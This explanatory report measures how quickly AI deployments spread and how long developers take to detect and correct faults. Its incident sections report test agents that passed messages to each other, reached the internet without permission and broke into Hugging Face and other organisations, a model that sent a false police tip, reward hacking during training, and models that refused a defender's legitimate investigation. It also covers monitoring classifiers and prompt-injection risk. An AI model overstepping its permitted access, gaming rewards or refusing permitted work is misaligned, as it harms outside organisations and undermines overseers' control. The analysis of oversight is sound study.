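The project's official registry, a public list of servers, opened in September 2025. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) reported close to 2,000 entries that November. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took later snapshots. The most recent count comes from *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an online tracker.

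| Date | Servers in the official registry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Close to 2,000 | Model Context Protocol |
| August 2026 | 21,643 | Kraishan |
| 24 October 2026 | 49,562 | Wang and colleagues |
| November 2026 | 64,935 | *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* |

Over the year, the doubling time was

T = 12 / log₂(64,935 / 2,000) = 12 / 5.02 = 2.4 months

A separate measurement supports the growth seen between August and October. Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 registry entries in October and found the publication history of 991. Of these, 581 (59%) had first appeared after late August, which is close to the 56% implied by the August and October snapshots.

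Some of the earlier growth probably came from existing servers that joined the registry late. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers around the time the registry had 2,000. Tang and colleagues later searched 17 marketplaces and found 124,267 different servers with accessible code, offering 1.3 million tools. These two counts suggest a doubling time of roughly three months, although they are based on different definitions of a server. Tang and colleagues started from 368,754 valid listings, so adding up the marketplaces' totals would have counted each server about three times.

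A listed server may not work or may have no users. When Wang and colleagues contacted their 1,000 servers on 24 October, 40 were unreachable. A month later, 119 were unreachable, including 34 of the original 40, so most of these failures were probably lasting.

A server can also change after people have connected to it. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 had moved their connection to a different host while keeping the same name. Many of these moves may be ordinary changes of hosting company, but MCP does not notify users of them, so someone who approved a connection could later be sending data to another company's machine without knowing it.

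A user can disconnect an MCP server immediately, and its operator can shut it down for everyone. The service it connects to, such as an email provider, can cancel the server's access. Removing the server's name from the registry has less effect. It should stop new installations but leave existing ones in place, because an application looks up the name when the user installs the server.

Nobody can change all the servers at once. In July 2026 the project revised how applications and servers begin a conversation. Three months later, Wang and colleagues could determine which version 626 of the servers they studied supported, and 80% of those supported only the old one. Over the following month, they were able to recheck 422 of the old-version servers, and only 27 had added the new version. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single internet domain, so one operator may have made most of the changes.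 Operators had little reason to hurry because the old version still worked. They might respond faster to a dangerous flaw.

### What a personal agent can do with an account

OpenAI's dots show how much access one person can give an agent. *Introducing dots* presented them on 29 September 2026 as always-on agents, which keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own computer, which OpenAI runs, and works across the apps its user connects. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

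OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. On 2 December it extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where regulatory approvals had taken longer. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now also sign in to websites with saved passwords, and that Plus users in the US can approve purchases within ChatGPT.

Users can let ChatGPT act in connected apps without asking each time. According to an OpenAI help page, when ChatGPT asks for permission, a user can refuse, allow one action or allow future low-risk actions on the same account. For some personal accounts, the user can choose "always allow", which covers supported actions without further prompts. OpenAI does not offer that option for actions that need an additional safety review. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes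 rules that users can write themselves and a separate check before a dot acts.

Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that when a user approves a website login for a task, the dot stays signed in after the task ends, until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Passwords from the password manager 1Password are not visible to the model. A harmful web page could still contain hidden instructions for the dot, and OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it.

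The number of integrations can therefore grow while the number of users stays the same. If a million people each connect one account and later connect three more, the number of connected accounts doubles twice, to four million. Company defaults can speed this up. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Dots became available to eligible company workspaces on 18 November unless an administrator opted out.

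According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a user can pause a dot at any time, stop a single task or disconnect an account. OpenAI could presumably stop every dot at once, because they all run on its computers. None of these steps reverses what the agent has already done. A shop may take back a mistaken purchase within days, but someone who has read a mistaken email will still know what it said.

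### Copies of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model usually uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face, and many people who download it modify it. They may store its parameters less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer, or train it further on their own examples. Further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who modifies the model can upload their version under a new name for others to copy and modify.

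Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use these copies. Automated systems often download the same file again each time they set up a new machine or test a program. But a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds only one to the count. The count may also miss copies downloaded from other sites.

The distortion can be large for the software kits that programmers use to build MCP connections. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports about 656 million downloads of the Python and TypeScript kits in 30 days, or about 10,000 for each of the 64,935 servers in the official registry at the time. Programmers also use the kits to build private servers and applications, but most of the downloads are probably automated.

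A more direct method is to look for running copies. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) describes a year of daily internet scans for Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. The researchers contacted every public address of the older IPv4 type on Ollama's port, checked for a valid reply and asked which models the machine held. Between February 2025 and February 2026, they found Ollama at 152,137 different addresses.

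This figure doesn't give the number of Ollama users either. Scans miss installations behind firewalls, which are probably the majority, and can count one machine several times because many internet connections change address over a year. A list of the models on a machine doesn't show how often anyone uses them. Still, the scans show that these machines were running Ollama when the researchers contacted them, which download counts can't show.

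### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. It runs on the user's device, takes instructions through messaging apps and can execute commands on the computer. Users can connect it to a commercial model through an API or to an open-weight model.

Nobody has a full count of OpenClaw installations, but security researchers have counted those that anyone can reach over the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) gives the first of these counts. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the counted installations are ones whose owners opened them to outsiders, deliberately or by mistake.

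On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) published a count of OpenClaw agents exposed online by the security company SecurityScorecard. Three days later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gave a much higher count. In late March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up the number during an interview with VentureBeat, which Claw Times (2026) reposted. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports a new Censys count from the end of March.

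| Date in 2026 | Installations reachable over the internet | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 9 February | 28,663 | SiliconANGLE |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 | Constantinescu |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |

The last two counts differ by a factor of eight, although both come from Censys data from around the same time. The lower figure is more reliable. It includes only machines that responded to a probe and that Censys identified as running OpenClaw, whereas Maor's search may have included old records or counted several services on the same machine.

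The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which counts are used. Maor said the number had risen from 230,000 to almost 500,000 in a week, which would mean a doubling time of about 6 days. The two Censys counts, taken 59 days apart, give 38 days. Over a month, the first rate would multiply installations by about 30 and the second by 1.7. Neither rate describes the whole period, since CyberDesserts reports that exposure peaked in February and then fell sharply.

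The number of shared skills is another measure of OpenClaw's growth. A skill is a set of written instructions that the agent follows to do a task, and people share skills through a public registry. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the registry grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days between March and June, a doubling time of 94 days. By 14 July, three weeks later, it held 68,096. At that growth rate, the next doubling would take almost a year.

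The registry grew faster than people could check it. In June, 78% of listings had no stars or comments. Of the skills Xiong and Zhang could read, 85% contained text that pointed to sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using passwords. Many skills need such abilities for legitimate work, so this doesn't mean that 85% were dangerous. Automated checks were unreliable. In a set of 276 skills, the three security scanners found an estimated 22% to 61% of those that human reviewers would have flagged.

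OpenClaw has no central off switch and no way to update all installations at once, according to Claw Times. Each owner has to install a fix separately, and most had not done so. In February, SecurityScorecard had already found that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 of the exposed installations.

Public warnings seemed to help. CyberDesserts credits them and changes by some operators for the fall in exposure after February. If the counts of 135,000 in February and 63,070 later are comparable, the number halved in about six weeks. But an installation also disappears from these scans when its owner puts it behind a firewall, so the fall doesn't show that people stopped using OpenClaw.

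### Cutting a connection and recalling a copy

| Kind of spread | Who can undo it | How quickly | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model available through an API | Developer, cloud platform or customer | The same day for Fable 5 in Copilot | Text and code it has already produced |
| Agent on its developer's computers, such as a dot | User, developer or connected service | Almost immediately, once someone acts | Sent messages, purchases and shared data |
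| MCP server | Its operator for everyone, or each user for their own connection | Almost immediately for one server, but months for a change across all servers | Data the server has already received |
| Agent on its users' computers, such as OpenClaw | Each owner | Weeks or longer, and never completely | Installations whose owners do nothing |
| Open-weight model | Each person who holds a copy | No time limit can be set | Any copy that someone keeps |

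A developer can ask Hugging Face to remove an open-weight model. This stops new downloads from that page, but anyone who already has the file can upload it elsewhere. The developer usually doesn't know who has a copy, so it can't contact them all about a fault.

Even when nobody can recall a piece of software, the developer of the model it depends on may be able to withdraw that model. If an OpenClaw user relies on a commercial model, the model's developer can block the user's account, and the agent stops working until the user connects another model. If the agent uses an open-weight model running on the same computer, only the owner can stop it, unless someone else gains control of the machine or cuts off its power or internet connection.

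## How long do AI companies take to notice a problem and correct it?

In the best-documented cases, AI companies took between three days and eleven months to recognise a problem, then usually began to correct it within a day. This contrast depends partly on when a company is considered to have recognised the problem. In at least one case, employees saw warning signs weeks before anyone with the authority to act understood them.

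### The corrections open to a developer

A correction is any change a developer makes to a deployed model to limit harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds, which a developer can combine. Each reduces a different part of the footprint or the harm it does:

| Correction | Example | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking an account or a group of users | Users |
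| Frequency limits | Capping the number of replies per hour | Work done by running instances |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering replies, or shortening the text a model can take in | Harm per user-day |
| Use-case restrictions | Prohibiting high-stakes applications | Integrations |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market or destroying it | Everything |

This list has no separate entry for a rollback, which puts an earlier version of the model back in service. A rollback shuts down one version but leaves customers with a working product, so it costs the developer much less than a full shutdown. It only helps if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

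O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity. A company first decides which events should trigger a correction and who may order one. It then monitors the model, carries out the correction when necessary, and repairs the model and restores service. In one invented example, a company raises its usage limits, and people use the model's agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company learns of this from journalists and brings back the old limits for several months, except for customers such as emergency services.

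Companies may hesitate to correct a model because doing so can damage their reputation, reduce their revenue and expose them to legal claims, especially if customers have built products that stop working without the model. A company that withdraws a model as a precaution may also lose ground to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers reserve the right to make corrections in their contracts and agree on fallback systems in advance. They also want companies to coordinate their responses so that each loses less by being cautious, but none of these measures work for open-weight models.

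### A released product: the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). The company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd praise on social media while OpenAI monitored its own data and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

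Late that night, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions.

The whole reaction therefore took about five days, including three for detection. The last stage, reach, took a full day even though OpenAI controlled every server.

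Five days is fast, but the update went to 500 million weekly users. In the four days between the end of the release and the end of the rollback, those users accumulated between about 290 million user-days, if each used ChatGPT once a week, and 2 billion, if all used it daily. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of users for those four days, the total would have been 3 to 20 million. Complaints might have taken longer to build up, but the flattery was so easy to see that the 5 million people in that group would probably have noticed it too.

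Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the release that the model felt slightly off, but results from automated tests and a trial with a small group of users were good, and none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the results were good.

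### An internal test: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models that were taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
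|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents, which it was not supposed to be able to do |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test but let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident |
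| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July instead of 11 July. The dates probably differ because the sources define the attack differently. By 9 July, the agents had already entered a program run by another company's customer, and they later used that program as a base.

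Detection took eight days from 11 July, and attribution took one more. The first corrective action came on the day of the alert, far too late to limit the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the agents had copied some of the company's source code by 00:50 on 13 July, about 44 hours later. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion itself when the two companies compared findings.

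The earlier dates suggest instead that staff had at least partly detected the problem and identified its source, but failed in deciding how to respond. A team noticed the activity in late May, about two weeks after the first message, and the tests that led to the intrusion were still running 54 days later. By 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, staff had traced the suspicious activity to the right test.

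OpenAI gives several organisational reasons. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their importance when they dealt with the outage on 5 July. The behaviour was also partly a security problem and partly a problem of models pursuing their tasks in unacceptable ways, and different specialists handled each. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. Stopping an internal test would not have lost OpenAI any customers, so unclear rules about when to stop and who decides explain this case better than the commercial pressures that O'Brien and colleagues describe.

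The correction on 5 July was quick but did not last. OpenAI took the affected system offline that day and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. It also reported a flaw in outside software to the company that makes it. By just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents had internet access again. If reaction time ends only when a response has taken effect, it should be counted past this correction.

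The response after 19 July was more thorough and took longer. OpenAI began stopping the tests at once and removed the agents' known access on 20 July, but it did not shut down the last related version of the research model until 29 July. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

### Anthropic's delayed discoveries

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which staff found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic and an outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

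The earliest of these incidents took place in April, so it went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic started its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day after finding the first suspicious runs, and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified the organisations on Monday and the public the following Thursday. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything.

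In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after roughly an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic took months to discover some of the incidents.

Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a break-in from January, which went unnoticed for six to eight months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant records quickly, and the agent overlooked the batch containing the break-in. Staff came across that batch in August while preparing material for METR, the outside organisation that was to review the incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had tried to give up its task, but a flaw in the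 test prevented it, and the session ended only when its computing budget ran out.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A less serious case took longer to come to light. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic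 itself discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If that is right, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of the discovery.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip among several cases that it rates as much less severe than the break-ins. A company can search hundreds of millions of records for break-ins and still miss a different kind of problem, such as a web form that a model should not have submitted.

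### Eleven months without safety filters

Anthropic's longest delay involved a channel for outside contractors, whom the company pays to talk to its models and rate the replies. About 50,000 people had access to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build biological weapons did not run on this channel from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting intended for internal use had switched them off.

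The same setting switched off the records that reviewers would have used to notice the problem. Anthropic also missed it in a formal review of its models' risks, published in February 2026, nine months into the gap. In that review, Anthropic didn't consider the contractors' channel as a possible source of risk.

The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, or roughly 400,000 a day. Afterwards, Anthropic used a model to check everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tested the models' limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The delay seems to have done little harm, but Anthropic could not have known that while the filters were off.

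In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. Their access had lasted several weeks and had included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Which stage takes longest?

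| Case | From start to recognition | From recognition to correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Hours for a partial fix, 2 days for the rollback |
| Hugging Face intrusion, from 11 July | 8 days | First action the same day |
| Hugging Face incident, from the first message | 2 weeks | Nearly 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in found in July | 3 to 4 months | Tests stopped the same day |
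| Anthropic's January break-in | 6 to 8 months | The run had already ended |
| False police tip | More than 2 months | At most 19 days until the police knew |
| Missing filters | Up to 11 months | Before the end of the same 11 months |
| Contractors' unauthorised access | Several weeks | 90 minutes |

Detection took longest in most of these cases, often by a wide margin. The contractors' access took at least two weeks to detect, more than 200 times as long as a 90-minute correction. Halving that detection time would have saved at least a week, compared with 45 minutes from halving the correction time.

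The Hugging Face incident is an important exception, and it also shows a weakness in the other figures. Companies usually date detection from when someone responsible understood the problem. If a junior employee saw a sign earlier and nobody followed up, the delay is counted as slow detection even though the company was slow to decide. OpenAI's earlier signs are known publicly only because it published an unusually detailed timeline, and the other accounts may omit similar signs.

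The corrections also look fast because the table records only the first step. A company can pause a test in minutes but needs much longer to make it safe to restart. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and that some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

A fault is much easier to detect when users can see it. Hundreds of millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery, and many complained. People asking ordinary questions wouldn't notice a missing filter, and an internal test may have no users at all. A large user base can therefore help a company detect an obvious fault sooner, but it doesn't help with a hidden one.

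Outsiders also helped with several discoveries. Users complained about GPT-4o, a tip exposed the contractors' access, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and preparations for METR's review uncovered the January break-in. The delay therefore depends partly on luck. If OpenAI had said nothing in July, Anthropic might have taken longer to find its own incidents.

A company can notice a problem much sooner when it is already looking for it. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then still in training, was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. It discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier version, which suggests the fault went uncorrected for only about three days. Anthropic had built tools to detect this after an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, developed a similar habit that staff noticed only late in training.

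By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from before its release, faster than it could check them. The company stopped all changes to them for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults.

### Blocking first and investigating afterwards

Anthropic's main change was to let software act before a person decides anything. For its internal cybersecurity tests, the company built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Once the immediate danger has passed, people work out who or what was responsible and make the wider decision.

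Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards. It has now also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor the tests in real time and end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

When a classifier blocks dangerous actions automatically, the company's reaction time matters only for the actions it misses. If it catches 90% of them, someone still has to find the other 10%, which took Anthropic months in 2026. A classifier also recognises only the kinds of behaviour its designers had in mind. This one would probably not have stopped the false police tip, because that model was supposed to be using the web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic took a blunter approach after the tip came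 to light and cut live web access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI still leaves the decision to staff, but now expects them to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The alerts come from software that now reads the reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. The technical report sets a goal of sending the alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting dangerous behaviour, so the whole process should take about an hour. OpenAI is also working on tools that would stop a test if nobody answers, and eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully automatic.

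OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, which is at least nine days earlier than the alert of 19 July. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

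Released products already had much of this protection. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins. Companies had removed such safeguards from their tests to measure what the models could do, so the delays in those tests are a poor guide to how long a similar attack through ChatGPT or Claude would go unnoticed. But a safeguard can be off for months while everyone assumes it is on, as happened with the contractors' channel.

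### The cost of false alarms

Serious incidents are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs would give staff about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real one. At ten minutes each, one person would need nearly six weeks to check them.

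People who see hundreds of false alarms learn to expect them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. A more sensitive monitor can therefore slow a company's response if the company doesn't have enough people or good enough software to handle the warnings.

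Safeguards against attackers can also slow down defenders in an emergency, as they did when Hugging Face was investigating the attack. The team first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. Forlini reports that the team then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Ending one test run by mistake wastes some computing time, while withdrawing a popular model by mistake would interrupt the work of millions of people. Automatic action is therefore much easier to justify for narrow corrections, such as blocking a single action, than for shutting down a whole product. A company could let software make the narrow correction at once and leave the broad one to people, who would then have more time to decide.

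### The cases that nobody discloses

Nearly all of these incidents come from two companies that chose to publish detailed accounts, so an average of their delays would mean little. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. Companies that disclose nothing may notice and correct problems faster or slower than these.

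Some of the missing cases would shorten the average reaction time. A company has little reason to write about a fault that a monitor catches within a minute and that harms nobody. Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters presumably block a great many harmful requests every day, but these aren't counted as incidents with a reaction time of zero.

Other missing cases would lengthen it. Nobody can publish the delay for a problem that nobody has found, and any recent problem with a published delay must have had a short one. A fault that began in September 2026 and is still hidden in December will eventually have a delay of more than two months, but no list includes it yet. Companies also withhold some of what they know. The Next Web reports that Anthropic removed one incident from the public version of its August risk report, although a Claude model that reviewed the draft judged it one of the most informative.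 After discovering the missing filters, Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

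## How long do software fixes take to reach the systems that need them?

In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to finish fixing a software flaw that attackers were known to exploit, and they finished in only about a quarter of cases. The software's maker often has a fix ready long before then, but getting it onto every affected machine takes longer because the machines belong to others.

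### From discovery to installation

Fixing a software flaw usually takes five steps. First, an outside researcher, the maker or an attacker discovers the flaw. A well-meaning finder then reports it privately to the maker or, for open-source software, to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maker or maintainers write and test a fix, called a patch. They publish it, usually with a notice that gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Finally, whoever runs the software installs the patch. The time between the last two steps is called the remediation time.

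According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers usually publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovering it or, if the software's maker patches it early, about 45 days after the patch becomes available. The 45 days give system owners time to install the patch. Attackers can use that time too, because comparing the old and new versions of a program often reveals the flaw.

Users of a hosted model don't have to install fixes, because the developer changes the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Owners of MCP servers, OpenClaw agents and downloaded open-weight models have to install each fix themselves. Some faults may need both kinds of fix. For example, a developer might block dangerous requests to a customer's database within hours, but the flaw in the database software remains until the customer patches it.

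### EchoLeak: a slow fix that reached everyone at once

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. The flaw could have exposed a company's internal data without any employee clicking on anything. Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, discovered related problems in May and completed the repair that month. The two companies made the flaw public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said no customers had been affected and that customers didn't need to do anything.

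The repair took about four months, well over the usual 90 days, though customers spent no time installing it. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Fortune that the delay was partly because the flaw was new, and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. When the maker hosts a product, a fix doesn't have to wait for customers to install it, but the maker still needs time to understand a new kind of flaw.

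### CrowdStrike: a quick correction that took days to work

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty configuration file to those running Windows, and the machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

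Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these in recovery mode and delete the file, often after looking up the key to an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by the evening of 24 July in the US, and about 99% by 29 July. Reaching 97% took nearly six days, more than 100 times as long as withdrawing the file. Both percentages are of all the installations online before the update, including those that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered was lower.

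The failure also shows the danger of sending an update to everyone at once. The file crashed an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of its customers' machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within the hour because the effect was obvious. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them. A delay of a few hours is small compared with the weeks most organisations take to install a patch.

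### How long owners take to install a patch

The 43-day median comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which examined flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps this list of flaws, and system owners have good reason to fix them first because attackers have already used them. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations. The security company Zafran says the data included over a billion records of flaws detected on machines.

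Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives further results from Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon. Qualys counted each flaw on each machine separately and measured how many were still open at weekly intervals after CISA added the flaw to its list. Almost every measure became worse in 2025:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to a full fix (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
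| Flaws fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws not fixed at all (Zafran) | 12% | 16% |
| Still open 28 days after listing, counted by machine (Abbasi) | 27% | 35% |
| Listed flaws that the median organisation had to fix (CyberScoop) | 11 | 16 |

The 43-day median is misleading on its own because it almost certainly covers only completed fixes. Organisations had not finished in 74% of cases, so a median across all cases would be much longer. That 74% consists of 16% in which they had fixed nothing and 58% in which they had presumably patched only some machines.

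Abbasi reports a much shorter median of 9 days from detection to repair, and it did not change in 2025. The two medians probably differ because they measure different things. If a company patches 90 of its 100 machines on day 9 and the last one on day 43, the median machine waits 9 days but the company needs 43 to finish. A large organisation is also more likely to have a machine that it patches late. Suppose each machine independently has a 65% chance of getting the patch within 28 days. The chance that a company with ten affected machines patches all of them by then is

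0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

The real chance is higher, since one administrator often patches many machines together, but the company still depends on its slowest machine.

Abbasi also found that 9% of the flaws, about 47 million, had no near-term prospect of a repair. These can account for most of the exposure. Suppose a company has 100 affected machines, patches 91 of them after an average of 20 days and leaves the other nine unpatched for a year:

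91 × 20 = 1,820 machine-days

9 × 365 = 3,285 machine-days

The nine neglected machines account for 64% of the total exposure. Patching the other 91 machines twice as fast would cut the total by 18%, while patching the neglected nine on day 100 would cut it by 47% without changing the median. An attacker may also need only one unpatched machine to get into a network.

Owners closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of listed flaws on Qualys customers' machines rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. After 28 days, 184 million were still open. Abbasi concludes that people can't patch fast enough by hand and that companies need automatic repair, which Qualys sells. The backlog supports automation, though CrowdStrike's customers were relying on automatic updates when their machines crashed.

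### How long attackers wait

Attackers often start before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days in 2025, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch. The report, from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier values of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024.

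A negative mean doesn't show that attackers usually start before the patch. If they first exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is

(9 × 10 − 160) / 10 = −7 days

The median in this invented case is 10 days after the patch, so a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could explain much of the fall.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a fuller picture. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, looked at the 495 it added to its own list in the first half of 2026. It measured the time from a flaw's publication, instead of from the patch, to the earliest evidence of an attack. VulnCheck gives this distribution:

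| Time from publication to first known attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
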